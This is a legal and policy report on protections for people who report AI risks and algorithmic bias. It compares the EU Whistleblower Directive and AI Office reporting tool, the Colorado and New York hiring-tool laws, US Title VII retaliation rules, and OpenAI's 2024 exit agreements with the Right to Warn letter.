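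The Directive makes retaliation easier to prove by reversing the burden of proof. Suppose an engineer reports a breach in March and her employer dismisses her in May. She has to show that she made the report and lost her job, but she does not have to find evidence of her manager's motives. The court then presumes that the dismissal was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Minutes from January that record a decision to close her department might be enough, but a bad appraisal written in April after years of good ones probably would not. The employer can still dispute whether her report met the Directive's conditions.

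National law must make interim relief available to a whistleblower while her case is pending and give her full compensation if she wins. According to Koivula and Koch, remedies include reinstatement and back pay, and some countries offer additional damages. Member states must penalise employers who retaliate, obstruct a report or bring vexatious lawsuits, as well as workers who knowingly report false information.

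A worker may disclose trade secrets if she has reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary to reveal the breach. For a biased hiring tool, the selection rates and a description of the test would usually be necessary. Sending the tool's entire source code or the CVs of 10,000 applicants would be much harder to justify. She is not liable for how she obtained the information unless that was a crime in itself, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

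Evidence of ethnic bias raises a further difficulty because EU law places special restrictions on data about ethnicity. In the July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council allowed more providers and deployers to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This permission applies to the company, so an employee who secretly runs her own test can't easily rely on it.

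Under Article 24 of the Whistleblower Directive, no agreement, workplace policy or condition of employment can waive or limit a worker's rights under the directive, and this includes clauses that force future disputes into arbitration. A confidentiality agreement therefore remains valid for ordinary business information but does not prevent a protected report. This protection only recently began to cover reports of AI Act breaches. According to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, the Commission told potential users of the tool in 2025 that they had no protection if reporting a breach of the Act violated a non-disclosure agreement.

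### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's (AIWI) *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) describes it as the world's first channel dedicated to AI whistleblowers. AIWI helped draft the tool's policies, so it is not a neutral source, but it also cautioned that it could not verify the protections in practice.

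The Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a company that the AI Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. Reports can concern providers of general-purpose models and the AI systems that the AI Office supervises in place of national authorities, such as a hiring tool whose developer also built the underlying model.

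By mid-2026 the Commission was also inviting reports from people connected to deployers, according to Latvijas Banka and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). This has limited effect because, under the amended Article 75, the AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. An employee of a supermarket that uses a chatbot company's hiring tool would therefore have to report the supermarket to a national authority.

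Users of the tool can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. The AI Office can ask them questions and report progress through a secure inbox without learning who they are. Investigators often need to ask how someone obtained a figure, which a single anonymous letter does not allow. AIWI reports that three designated staff members receive all the reports and that the AI Office needs the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. Encryption does not hide clues in the documents themselves, so a company that recognises a spreadsheet may work out who sent it.

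According to Pingen, the AI Office commits to confirming receipt of a report within seven working days and telling the user within fourteen whether it has the authority to handle it. It should tell the user what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Article 6(4) of the Directive gives reports to EU bodies, including the AI Office, the same legal protection as reports to national authorities. The tool offers no financial reward.

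The European Commission's page about the tool has no figures on how many people have used it or what came of their reports. Member states must send the Commission yearly statistics on whistleblower reports, if these are available centrally, but that obligation concerns reports to national authorities.

People without a professional connection can use a separate form, described in the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. Anyone, including a rejected applicant or a campaign group, may complain if they believe that a system the AI Office supervises infringes the Act. But complainants must identify themselves, and the form does not cover the rules on general-purpose models.

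### The data scientist in December 2026

Suppose the data scientist at the Irish company in the earlier example discovers in December 2026 that its hiring tool, already on sale, passes women at 60% of the rate of equally qualified men. She would report this to a national authority rather than the AI Office, because her company did not develop the underlying model.

She would probably not be reporting a breach of the AI Act. Article 87 applies, but the Act's requirement to check hiring tools for bias does not, and on the best reading, the duty to report serious incidents does not either. Some other parts of the Act do apply, including the list of prohibited practices. Bias alone is not on that list, but emotion recognition in the workplace is, so she could report a likely breach if the tool also inferred candidates' emotions from video interviews.

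She could argue that selling a biased tool defeats the Act's purpose of protecting fundamental rights. But legislators deliberately gave companies more time to comply, and a court would hesitate to find that a company defeats a rule's purpose by using that time.

She has a better argument based on reasonable belief. The Commission announced that reports about the AI Act would be protected from 2 August 2026, and the article on serious incidents formally applies from that date. Many lawyers would need some time to work out why the company still has no duty. A data scientist who believed the Act already covered a biased hiring tool might well have had reasonable grounds, even if she was wrong. Her argument would be much weaker if the company's lawyers had explained the postponement to her in writing.

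**Data protection law** is a firmer basis, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is in the Directive's annex and a hiring tool processes applicants' personal data. The GDPR requires fair processing and restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. The employers in the example look only at applicants whom the tool has passed, so the tool effectively rejects the rest.

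The main responsibility under the GDPR probably lies with the company's customers, the employers, because they decide why to process the applications. The data scientist can still report them, because the Directive covers breaches at organisations she has contact with through her work. The company might dispute this if her contact with the employers is only indirect. Her case would be stronger if she described in her report how the tool uses personal data and sent it to an authority that handles data protection.

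**Product safety law** helps much less. AIWI argued in 2025 that the AI Act is a product safety law and that the Directive therefore already covered it. This argument has some merit, since the Act applies the EU's general rules on product surveillance to AI systems. But the Directive's annex refers to a set list of product laws, and the EU did not add the AI Act to that list. The Directive now covers the Act through Article 87 anyway, but the data scientist lacks a rule in the Act that already binds her company. Other product safety rules concern physical dangers, such as an AI toy that could injure a child.

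Consumer law does not fit either, because the tool's customers are businesses and its victims are job applicants. An analyst who found the same bias in a bank's lending model would have a stronger claim to protection, since the annex includes laws on consumer credit and banking.

The tool most obviously causes employers to break **equal-treatment law**, but the annex contains none of the EU's equal-treatment directives. The 2006 directive on equality between men and women at work has its own ban on retaliation. In *Hakelbracht* (2019), the Court of Justice applied that ban to a shop manager who lost her job after objecting to the rejection of a pregnant applicant. However, the shop manager's own employer had discriminated, whereas the data scientist would be complaining about her employer's customers. The ban also lacks the Whistleblower Directive's detailed rules on reporting channels, trade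 secrets and contracts.

Because the data scientist works in Ireland, she can also rely on Irish law. The Protected Disclosures Act 2014 protects workers who report a failure to comply with any legal obligation other than one under the worker's own contract, and this includes breaches of equal-treatment law. She is therefore probably protected in December 2026, but a colleague who made the same discovery in a country that had adopted only the Directive's minimum would depend on data protection law and on her own reasonable belief.

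### The data scientist in March 2028

In the original example, the company launched the tool in January 2028 and the data scientist found the gap on 1 March. By then the AI Act's rules on hiring tools apply. The company must have practices for detecting and correcting bias, and a gap of this size gives her reasonable grounds to believe those practices were inadequate. Article 87 protects her report even if an investigation later finds that the company ran every check the Act requires.

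She doesn't have to wait to see whether the company reports the incident. If her manager tells her on 2 March that nobody will inform the authorities, a breach is already very likely, and she can report that too. An instruction to delete the test results would be an attempt at concealment, which the Directive covers separately.

If she used the AI Office's tool by mistake, she might not hear until 21 March that the AI Office is not competent to handle her report. By then, the company's 15-day limit for reporting the incident would have passed. AIWI expects the AI Office to refer such cases to the national channels, but she would save time by going directly to a national authority.

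If she reports to an authority on 1 March and it takes no appropriate action, she could go public from about June, or September if the authority is allowed six months. She could go public earlier only under one of the other two conditions.

But if the company had launched the tool in November 2027 and had not significantly changed its design since, the Act would exempt it from the high-risk rules. She would again have no breach of those rules to report and would need the same arguments as in 2026. The data protection argument may have changed by then, because the Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. These were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* was published.

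### What the law leaves out

A worker who reports a danger that breaks no rule has no protection under the Directive, however serious the danger. The gap is smaller for the most capable general-purpose models, because their providers must assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignores a serious danger from such a model will often be breaching the Act. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity.

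The gap in protection is wider before release. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether protection extends to risks that arise only from a company's internal use of AI. The Act treats a provider's own first use of an AI system in the EU as putting it into service, which would cover some internal tools, but for general-purpose models it refers only to placing them on the market. An engineer worried about a model that the company uses only for its own research may therefore have no breach of the Act to report.

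National security is another exception. The AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Directive does not affect member states' security powers or their rules on classified information, and it covers reports about defence procurement only if a specific EU law does. An analyst who finds that a military surveillance system misidentifies people from one ethnic group would have to rely on national law for protection. The Directive also preserves legal professional privilege, so a company lawyer cannot rely on the Directive to reveal a client's confidences.

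Protection also depends on where the person works. The AI Act binds any provider that sells in the EU, including those in California, but the Directive does not protect an engineer who works in California under a Californian contract. AIWI points out that she can still use the AI Office's tool and rely on its confidentiality. US securities law may also protect her if her information shows that the company misled its shareholders.

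Sources disagree on whether EU law protects whistleblowers who work in the EU under a foreign contract. AIWI says protection depends on having a contract governed by EU law, while Koivula and Koch write that people based in the EU are covered even under a non-EU contract. Koivula and Koch are probably right, because EU rules on cross-border contracts generally prevent an employer from using a choice of foreign law to remove the mandatory protections of the country where the employee habitually works. An engineer in the Paris office of an American AI company should therefore have French protection, whatever law her contract names.

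### Differences between countries

All member states had adopted whistleblower laws by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch, although some were more than two years late. A Commission report in 2024 found that several of these laws still needed improvement, including on which breaches they covered and how they protected workers from retaliation.

How each country defined a breach is especially important for reports about violations of the AI Act. A national law that protects reports about any legal violation needs no amendment, but a law that copies the Directive's list may not mention the Act, and Koivula and Koch expected some countries to be late in adding it. A worker in a country that has not added it could argue that the Act is an EU regulation and so applies directly, without national law. Her employer could reply that Article 87 merely refers to a directive, and that under the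 Court of Justice's case law a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company. National courts must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as its wording allows, so the worker would have a reasonable chance of winning, but she would be taking a risk that a worker in a country with a broader law would not.

Practical support also varies by country. Belgium's Federal Institute for Human Rights offers whistleblowers legal, psychological and financial help. Germany's Federal Office of Justice receives reports and advises people before they report. France's Defender of Rights can investigate a complaint or direct it to the right authority. Ireland has a commissioner for protected disclosures but had not yet designated a specialised recipient for reports about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide.

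### Is the existing directive enough?

The AI Act deals with whistleblowing in one sentence, so the EU's legislators evidently thought that AI workers did not need a whistleblower law of their own. There is a good case for this, because the Directive already covers contractors and former staff, reverses the burden of proof and overrides confidentiality agreements. A special law for AI would also create disputes about which law applied. The data scientist's report concerns AI, personal data and sex discrimination, and she should not have to decide which of these it is mainly about to know whether she is protected.

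The weakness is in the list of laws the Directive covers. A worker who reports that a hiring tool mishandles applicants' data is protected throughout the EU, but if she reports that it discriminates against women, her protection may depend on the country, the tool's launch date and how well she understood a complicated postponement. The rules against retaliation would work just as well for discrimination as for data protection, so the EU could close much of this gap by adding the equal-treatment directives to the annex. The Directive required the Commission to report by 17 December 2025 on how the national laws were working and to consider extending protection to further areas.

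Equal-treatment law would not help an engineer who sees a danger that no law yet forbids. To protect her, the EU would have to extend the Directive beyond breaches to cover serious risks. Courts would then have to decide which risks are serious enough, without a legal standard to compare them with. There is a strong argument for accepting that uncertainty with AI, because its rules arrive years after its products.

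## Colorado's duty to report algorithmic discrimination, and US protection for reporting bias

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required companies to tell the state attorney general when one of their AI systems had discriminated. In May 2026, before anyone had enforced that law, the state passed a replacement without that duty. Federal law has no general duty of this kind either, so a US authority will usually learn about a biased hiring tool only if an applicant complains or an insider reports it. The insider's protection comes from civil rights statutes, mainly Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination.

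### What the 2024 Act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which using an AI system leads to unlawful differences in treatment or impact that disadvantage a person or group because of a protected trait. These traits included race, sex, age, disability, limited English proficiency and reproductive health. A "condition" can last for months, so the term fits a pattern of bias better than the EU's "incident or malfunction". The definition also covered discrimination against a single person. Because the difference had to be unlawful, the reporting duty depended on what other discrimination laws prohibited.

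Under the Act, a company did not commit algorithmic discrimination by running a system solely to test it for bias, or solely to widen its pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The duty covered high-risk systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone's job, education, housing, credit, insurance, healthcare, legal services or essential government services. Developers (the Act's term for providers) and deployers had different obligations.

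| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the duty | Its own testing shows that a system in use has caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused, algorithmic discrimination, or a deployer credibly reports that it has | It discovers that the system has caused algorithmic discrimination |
| What to disclose | Known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination from the system's intended uses | The discovery |
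| To whom | The attorney general and all known deployers and other developers of the system | The attorney general |
| By when | Without unreasonable delay, and within 90 days | Without unreasonable delay, and within 90 days |

Suppose a company in Denver sells the hiring tool from the earlier example, which passes 20% of men and 12% of equally qualified women. If its data scientist found the gap on 1 March, the company would have had until 30 May to notify the attorney general and every employer it knew was using the tool. Each employer would then have had reason to check its own hiring. If it discovered discrimination, it would have had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

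An employer had more room to avoid reporting than the tool's developer did. The developer had to report once unlawful discrimination was reasonably likely, while the employer had to report only discrimination that the tool had actually caused. The employer could also argue that it had discovered only a disparity, which might have a lawful justification.

The Act required most deployers to review each system for discrimination at least once a year. Many employers with fewer than fifty staff were exempt from the review but still had to report any discrimination they discovered. A credible report from a deployer could trigger the developer's own duty to report, but the Act did not require the deployer to send the developer anything.

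If a company complied with the reporting duty and its other obligations under the Act, the court would presume that it had used reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company that found and fixed a violation through its own review also had a defence if it followed a recognised risk-management framework. But the presumption and the defence applied only in cases brought by the attorney general. A rejected applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, perhaps using the company's notice as evidence.

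### From delay to repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it, according to *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* by Forman, Glasser and Shah. The Act was due to take effect in February 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that legislators could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. In a special session later that year, they agreed only to postpone the Act to June 2026.

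On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), xAI argued that the Act was unconstitutionally vague and violated free speech by requiring AI outputs to conform to the state's views. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, in what the National Law Review reports was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under a presidential order of December 2025.

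The attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to pause enforcement. On 27 April, *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) barred him from investigating or taking enforcement action over violations of the Act, or of any replacement passed in that session, until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

### Whether the duty is still law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals and rewrites the whole part of the state code that contained the 2024 Act. The new text does not require anyone to notify the attorney general of discrimination, and the legislature's staff summary, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), lists no such duty.

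The repeal of the 2024 Act takes effect with most of the new law on 1 January 2027. A few provisions, mainly instructions to the attorney general to write rules, took effect on signature. On a literal reading, the 2024 Act therefore came into force on 30 June 2026 and remains law until the end of the year. However, Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) states that the 2024 Act "will not take effect", and in November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) called it "never implemented".

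In practice they are right. Only the attorney general can enforce the 2024 Act, and the court order bars him from doing so for anything that happens in 2026. On the literal reading, a company that discovered discrimination on 1 July had to report it by 29 September, but it would not face enforcement if it failed to. If a company discovers discrimination on or after 3 October, the 90-day limit does not expire until the repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027 or later.

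### The arguments over the Act

Businesses objected mainly to the cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports concerns that the law would significantly burden companies with staff or customers in Colorado, and warnings that technology companies would avoid the state.

Polis's more basic objection, in his 2024 signing letter, was that the Act regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, while discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct. This overstates the difference. US employment law has covered unintentional discrimination since the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, and the Act applied only to impacts that were already unlawful.

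The Justice Department argued that requiring companies to mitigate algorithmic discrimination violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026), it also challenged the law's exception for diversity programmes, which the rewrite leaves out. The equal protection argument has some force against that exception, because it treated efforts to favour some groups differently from other uses of the same software. The argument is weaker against a duty to report, because such a duty does not tell a company whom to hire.

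*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the civil liberties group EPIC, criticises the replacement law for removing important safety and testing requirements. The removed provisions include the duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and mandatory risk-management programmes, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026).

Those programmes probably accounted for most of the cost. Legislators could have dropped them and kept the notice to the attorney general, which is cheap to write, although it may lead to expensive litigation. But a duty to report discovered discrimination works poorly on its own, because a company can avoid it by not testing. EPIC's complaint about the loss of testing is therefore also a good argument about reporting.

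### What companies must do from 2027

Under the new Colorado law, a deployer must tell people when it will use an automated tool to materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's role. They can then ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, for a person to reconsider the decision. These rights help a woman whose CV contains an error, but the explanation she receives will not show that the tool rejects women more often than men.

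A developer must still tell its customers about the tool's known limitations and risks, and notify them within a reasonable time when those limitations change. The Denver company would therefore probably have to warn employers about the gap between men and women, but not the attorney general. Developers and customers must both keep relevant records for at least three years.

The law also confirms that developers and deployers can be liable under state anti-discrimination law, with fault divided between them. If a customer used the tool as intended, the vendor cannot use a contract to make the customer cover damages for the vendor's own discrimination. This gives vendors a financial reason to look for bias, which partly makes up for the lack of a duty to report it.

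Enforcement may start slowly. The attorney general must normally allow 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, except for knowing or repeated violations. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, notes that the attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wanted a binding delay of at least twelve months instead. April's court order also covers the new law, and xAI has 28 days after the final rules to request its injunction. The law could therefore apply for months before the attorney general can enforce it. The Federal Trade Commission still opposes the law because it does not consider the narrowing sufficient, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

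The US does have narrower duties to give authorities information about bias. A separate Colorado law from 2021 requires insurers to assess whether their algorithms discriminate unfairly and to give the results to the insurance commissioner. The federal Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many lenders to report the outcome of each mortgage application along with the applicant's race and sex. Regulators and researchers can look for patterns in this data, though lenders do not have to decide whether they have discriminated. There is no comparable reporting requirement for job applications.

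### New York's duty to audit and publish

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools covered by the law, whether or not anyone has found a problem. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates in the city at least ten business days' notice.

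The audit uses the same ratio of selection rates as the four-fifths rule. The Denver company's tool would have a ratio of 0.60 for women, and any employer using it in New York whose audit found the same result would have to publish that ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.60 and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. The employer doesn't have to notify any authority of the result.

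Compliance appears to be poor. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether an employer is exempt or breaking the law, which the paper calls "null compliance".

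The city did little to detect violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency that enforces the law. The agency had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

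Colorado's reporting duty would have had a similar problem, because a lack of reports to the attorney general could have meant either that there was no discrimination or that nobody had looked for it. An annual audit at least requires someone to calculate the ratio. If New York also required employers to send every result to a regulator, the regulator could see which ratios were low and which employers had sent nothing. Enforcement in both places would still depend partly on insiders who know that the tool exists.

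### How Title VII protects a worker who reports bias

Neither Colorado act protects employees who report discrimination. The 2024 Act provided only that it did not restrict anyone's ability to cooperate with law enforcement, which would not have stopped an employer from dismissing an employee who did so. Local Law 144 has no such protection either.

Section 704(a) of Title VII forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee or applicant for opposing a practice that Title VII makes unlawful, or for taking part in a charge, investigation or lawsuit under it. Title VII applies to employers with at least 15 employees. It generally doesn't protect independent contractors, whereas the EU's Whistleblower Directive does.

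A biased hiring tool can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate. This is the disparate-impact rule from *Griggs*, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity based on race, sex or another trait the statute protects. The employer can then justify the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary to the business. Even then, the applicant can win by identifying an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

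To keep her protection, the data scientist needs a reasonable, good-faith belief that the practice was unlawful, but she does not have to prove that it was. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected a retaliation claim because no reasonable person could have believed that a single offensive remark violated Title VII. A gap of 8 percentage points among 10,000 equally qualified applicants is far stronger evidence. Her employer would have a better argument that her belief was unreasonable if she had seen one woman fewer than expected in a group of twenty.

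She also has to make clear that she is objecting to discrimination. An email warning that "selection metrics are outside tolerance" might mean only that the model needs maintenance. If she writes that the tool appears to discriminate against women and that the company should stop using it, her employer cannot easily claim to have misunderstood.

Section 704(a) does not specify whom a worker must object to. A complaint to her manager or to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for employment discrimination, counts. Even a public protest can count, so in principle Title VII gives more protection than the EU directive to workers who go to the press. But the worker must object in a reasonable manner, and courts weigh her interest in opposing discrimination against the employer's interest in loyalty and confidentiality. She would seriously risk losing her protection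 if she gave a journalist thousands of applicants' CVs.

Retaliation is harder to prove in the US than in the EU. After *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), a worker must show that her employer would not have acted against her if she had not complained. Close timing between her report and a dismissal helps, but it does not automatically shift the burden of proof to the employer. She must normally file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days, or 300 days in states such as Colorado that have their own agency. She can win reinstatement and back pay, but the statute caps compensatory and punitive damages together at $50,000 to $300,000, depending on the employer's size.

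### Customers, auditors and vendors

**Bias against customers.** Title VII covers unlawful employment practices, so it usually does not protect a worker who objects to discrimination against customers or the public. In *Wimmer v. Suffolk County Police Department* (1999), a federal appeals court denied protection to a police trainee who complained that officers discriminated against the public. An analyst who reports that a store's facial-recognition system wrongly flags Black customers as thieves would have the same difficulty.

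She may be able to use Section 1981, an older law that prohibits racial discrimination in making contracts, including purchases. The Supreme Court held in *CBOCS West v. Humphries* (2008) that the law also prohibits retaliation. But it covers only intentional discrimination based on race, so it would be hard to apply to an AI system that disadvantages Black customers by accident.

**Staff whose job is to audit.** Some courts have applied a "manager rule", which denies protection to an employee who handles discrimination complaints as part of her job unless she steps outside that role. The federal appeals court that covers Colorado applied the rule against an in-house lawyer in *Weeks v. Kansas* (2012), but that opinion is not binding precedent. Appeals courts for other regions rejected the rule for Title VII in *DeMasters v. Carilion Clinic* (2015) and *Patterson v. Georgia Pacific* (2022).

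The courts that rejected the rule have the better argument. Section 704(a) protects an employer's "employees" and makes no exception by job title. The rule would also remove protection from the people most likely to find a biased pattern. But a bias auditor in Denver can't count on a court accepting that argument. She would be safer stating her objection explicitly, in addition to filing her usual report, and taking it beyond her normal reporting line if her manager ignores it.

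**Employees of an AI vendor.** The data scientist's company sells the tool, and its customers do the hiring. She is probably still protected, because Section 704(a) covers opposing "any practice" that Title VII makes unlawful, whether or not the practice is her own employer's. In *Flowers v. Columbia College Chicago* (2005), a federal appeals court held that an employer may not punish a worker for opposing another employer's discrimination.

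Her employer may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, a federal court in California held in 2024 that a vendor could count as its customers' agent under anti-discrimination law. If her employer counts as one, the data scientist is reporting her own company's unlawful practice. She is therefore in a better position than her Irish counterpart in December 2026, who has to argue about whether the EU's list of covered laws includes the breach.

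### Credit, housing and state law

An analyst who reports bias in lending is often better protected than one who reports bias in hiring. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects only credit applicants from retaliation, but Section 1057 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act protects employees who work on consumer financial products. They are protected when they report violations of consumer financial laws, including the ban on credit discrimination, to their employer or a government authority. Section 1057 also covers employees of companies that provide services to lenders, so an engineer at a firm that sells credit-scoring software may qualify.

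Section 1057 also makes retaliation easier to prove. The worker only has to show that her report contributed to the employer's action. The employer then loses unless it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. The worker has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

The Fair Housing Act has broader but less precise wording. It forbids coercing, threatening or interfering with a person for helping others exercise their housing rights. In *Smith v. Stechel* (1975), a federal appeals court allowed a claim by property managers who alleged that their employer had dismissed them for renting to minority tenants. An employee who reports a biased tenant-screening tool could make a similar argument, but would have to connect the report to the rights of actual or prospective tenants.

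State law can fill some of the gaps. Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act forbids any person, "whether or not an employer", to discriminate against someone for opposing an unlawful employment practice. That wording fits the situation of an AI vendor's employee well, and the act also covers small employers that Title VII exempts.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The EEOC then decided that by the end of September 2025 it would close its pending charges based only on disparate impact. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion and the EEOC's proposal to withdraw its guidelines were further steps away from enforcing these rules.

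The data scientist could therefore report a strong case of disparate impact to the EEOC, and the agency might do nothing. Her own protection against retaliation is more secure. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and rejected applicants can still sue. If her employer dismissed her, she would be alleging retaliation, which is intentional conduct and falls outside the order.

Because the Justice Department considers the rule against the practice unconstitutional, her employer might argue that no one could reasonably believe the practice was unlawful. That argument is weak as long as the 1991 statute stands, because courts judge her belief by the statute and their own precedents, and it is hardly unreasonable to rely on a rule that Congress enacted. She could strengthen her position by also reporting any evidence of intentional discrimination, such as a manager who knows about the gap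 and keeps the tool because he prefers to hire men.

The same protection applies to workers who object to how a company corrects bias. Title VII forbids employers to adjust employment test results based on race or sex, so an engineer who reports that the company is adding points to women's test scores would be opposing an unlawful practice.

If the Supreme Court struck down disparate-impact liability, later reports based on selection rates alone would be much harder to protect under Title VII, and state law would matter more. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in hiring, even if the discrimination is unintended.

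## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the gaps in US federal law

A US worker who reports that an AI system discriminates can rely on civil rights law. Federal law offers much less protection to a private-sector worker who thinks an AI model is dangerous for another reason, such as that it could help someone make a biological weapon. Her report has to qualify under laws on securities, workplace safety, trade secrets or government contracts, none of which Congress wrote with AI in mind. A 2024 dispute at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, showed how little these laws can help.

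### The exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign an agreement with non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. According to the Vox passage quoted by Willison (2024), the agreement forbade them from ever criticising the company, and even admitting it existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Vox thought this was probably worth millions of dollars. In a follow-up quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Vox described two cases in which the company set a seven-day deadline.

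Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, left that spring without signing the exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He estimated that this was about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal preserved his right to criticise the company, but he still could not reveal everything he knew, because he had accepted a duty of confidentiality when he joined.

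OpenAI backed down within about a week. In a 23 May memo reported by NBC Los Angeles (2024), it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from the clauses they had signed. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) notes an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee.

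Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said that he had not known about the threat to equity. Vox then obtained documents containing the equity terms, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed them. The signatures mean that the terms had passed through senior management, though they do not prove that Altman had read the clause. In April 2025 a former employee disputed Altman's account in a court declaration, filed when twelve former staff sought to support Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025).

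No court or regulator forced the reversal. Sayidali and colleagues attribute it to media coverage and conclude that the law offered Kokotajlo scant protection.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven signatories were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

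The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. That leaves employees among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help them, they wrote, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked advanced AI companies to make four commitments:

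- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit"
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets
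- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The word "hindering" covers more than OpenAI had conceded in its memo. Shares in a private company have no open market, so staff usually depend on the company to organise sales. A company could keep its promise never to cancel a critic's equity and still keep the critic from selling it for years by excluding them from those sales.

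The most far-reaching request concerned publishing confidential information. The signatories accepted that staff should use an anonymous process first once an adequate one existed, but said staff should remain free to go to the public until then. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline for staff. It did not adopt the four commitments, although it later published a policy on raising concerns.

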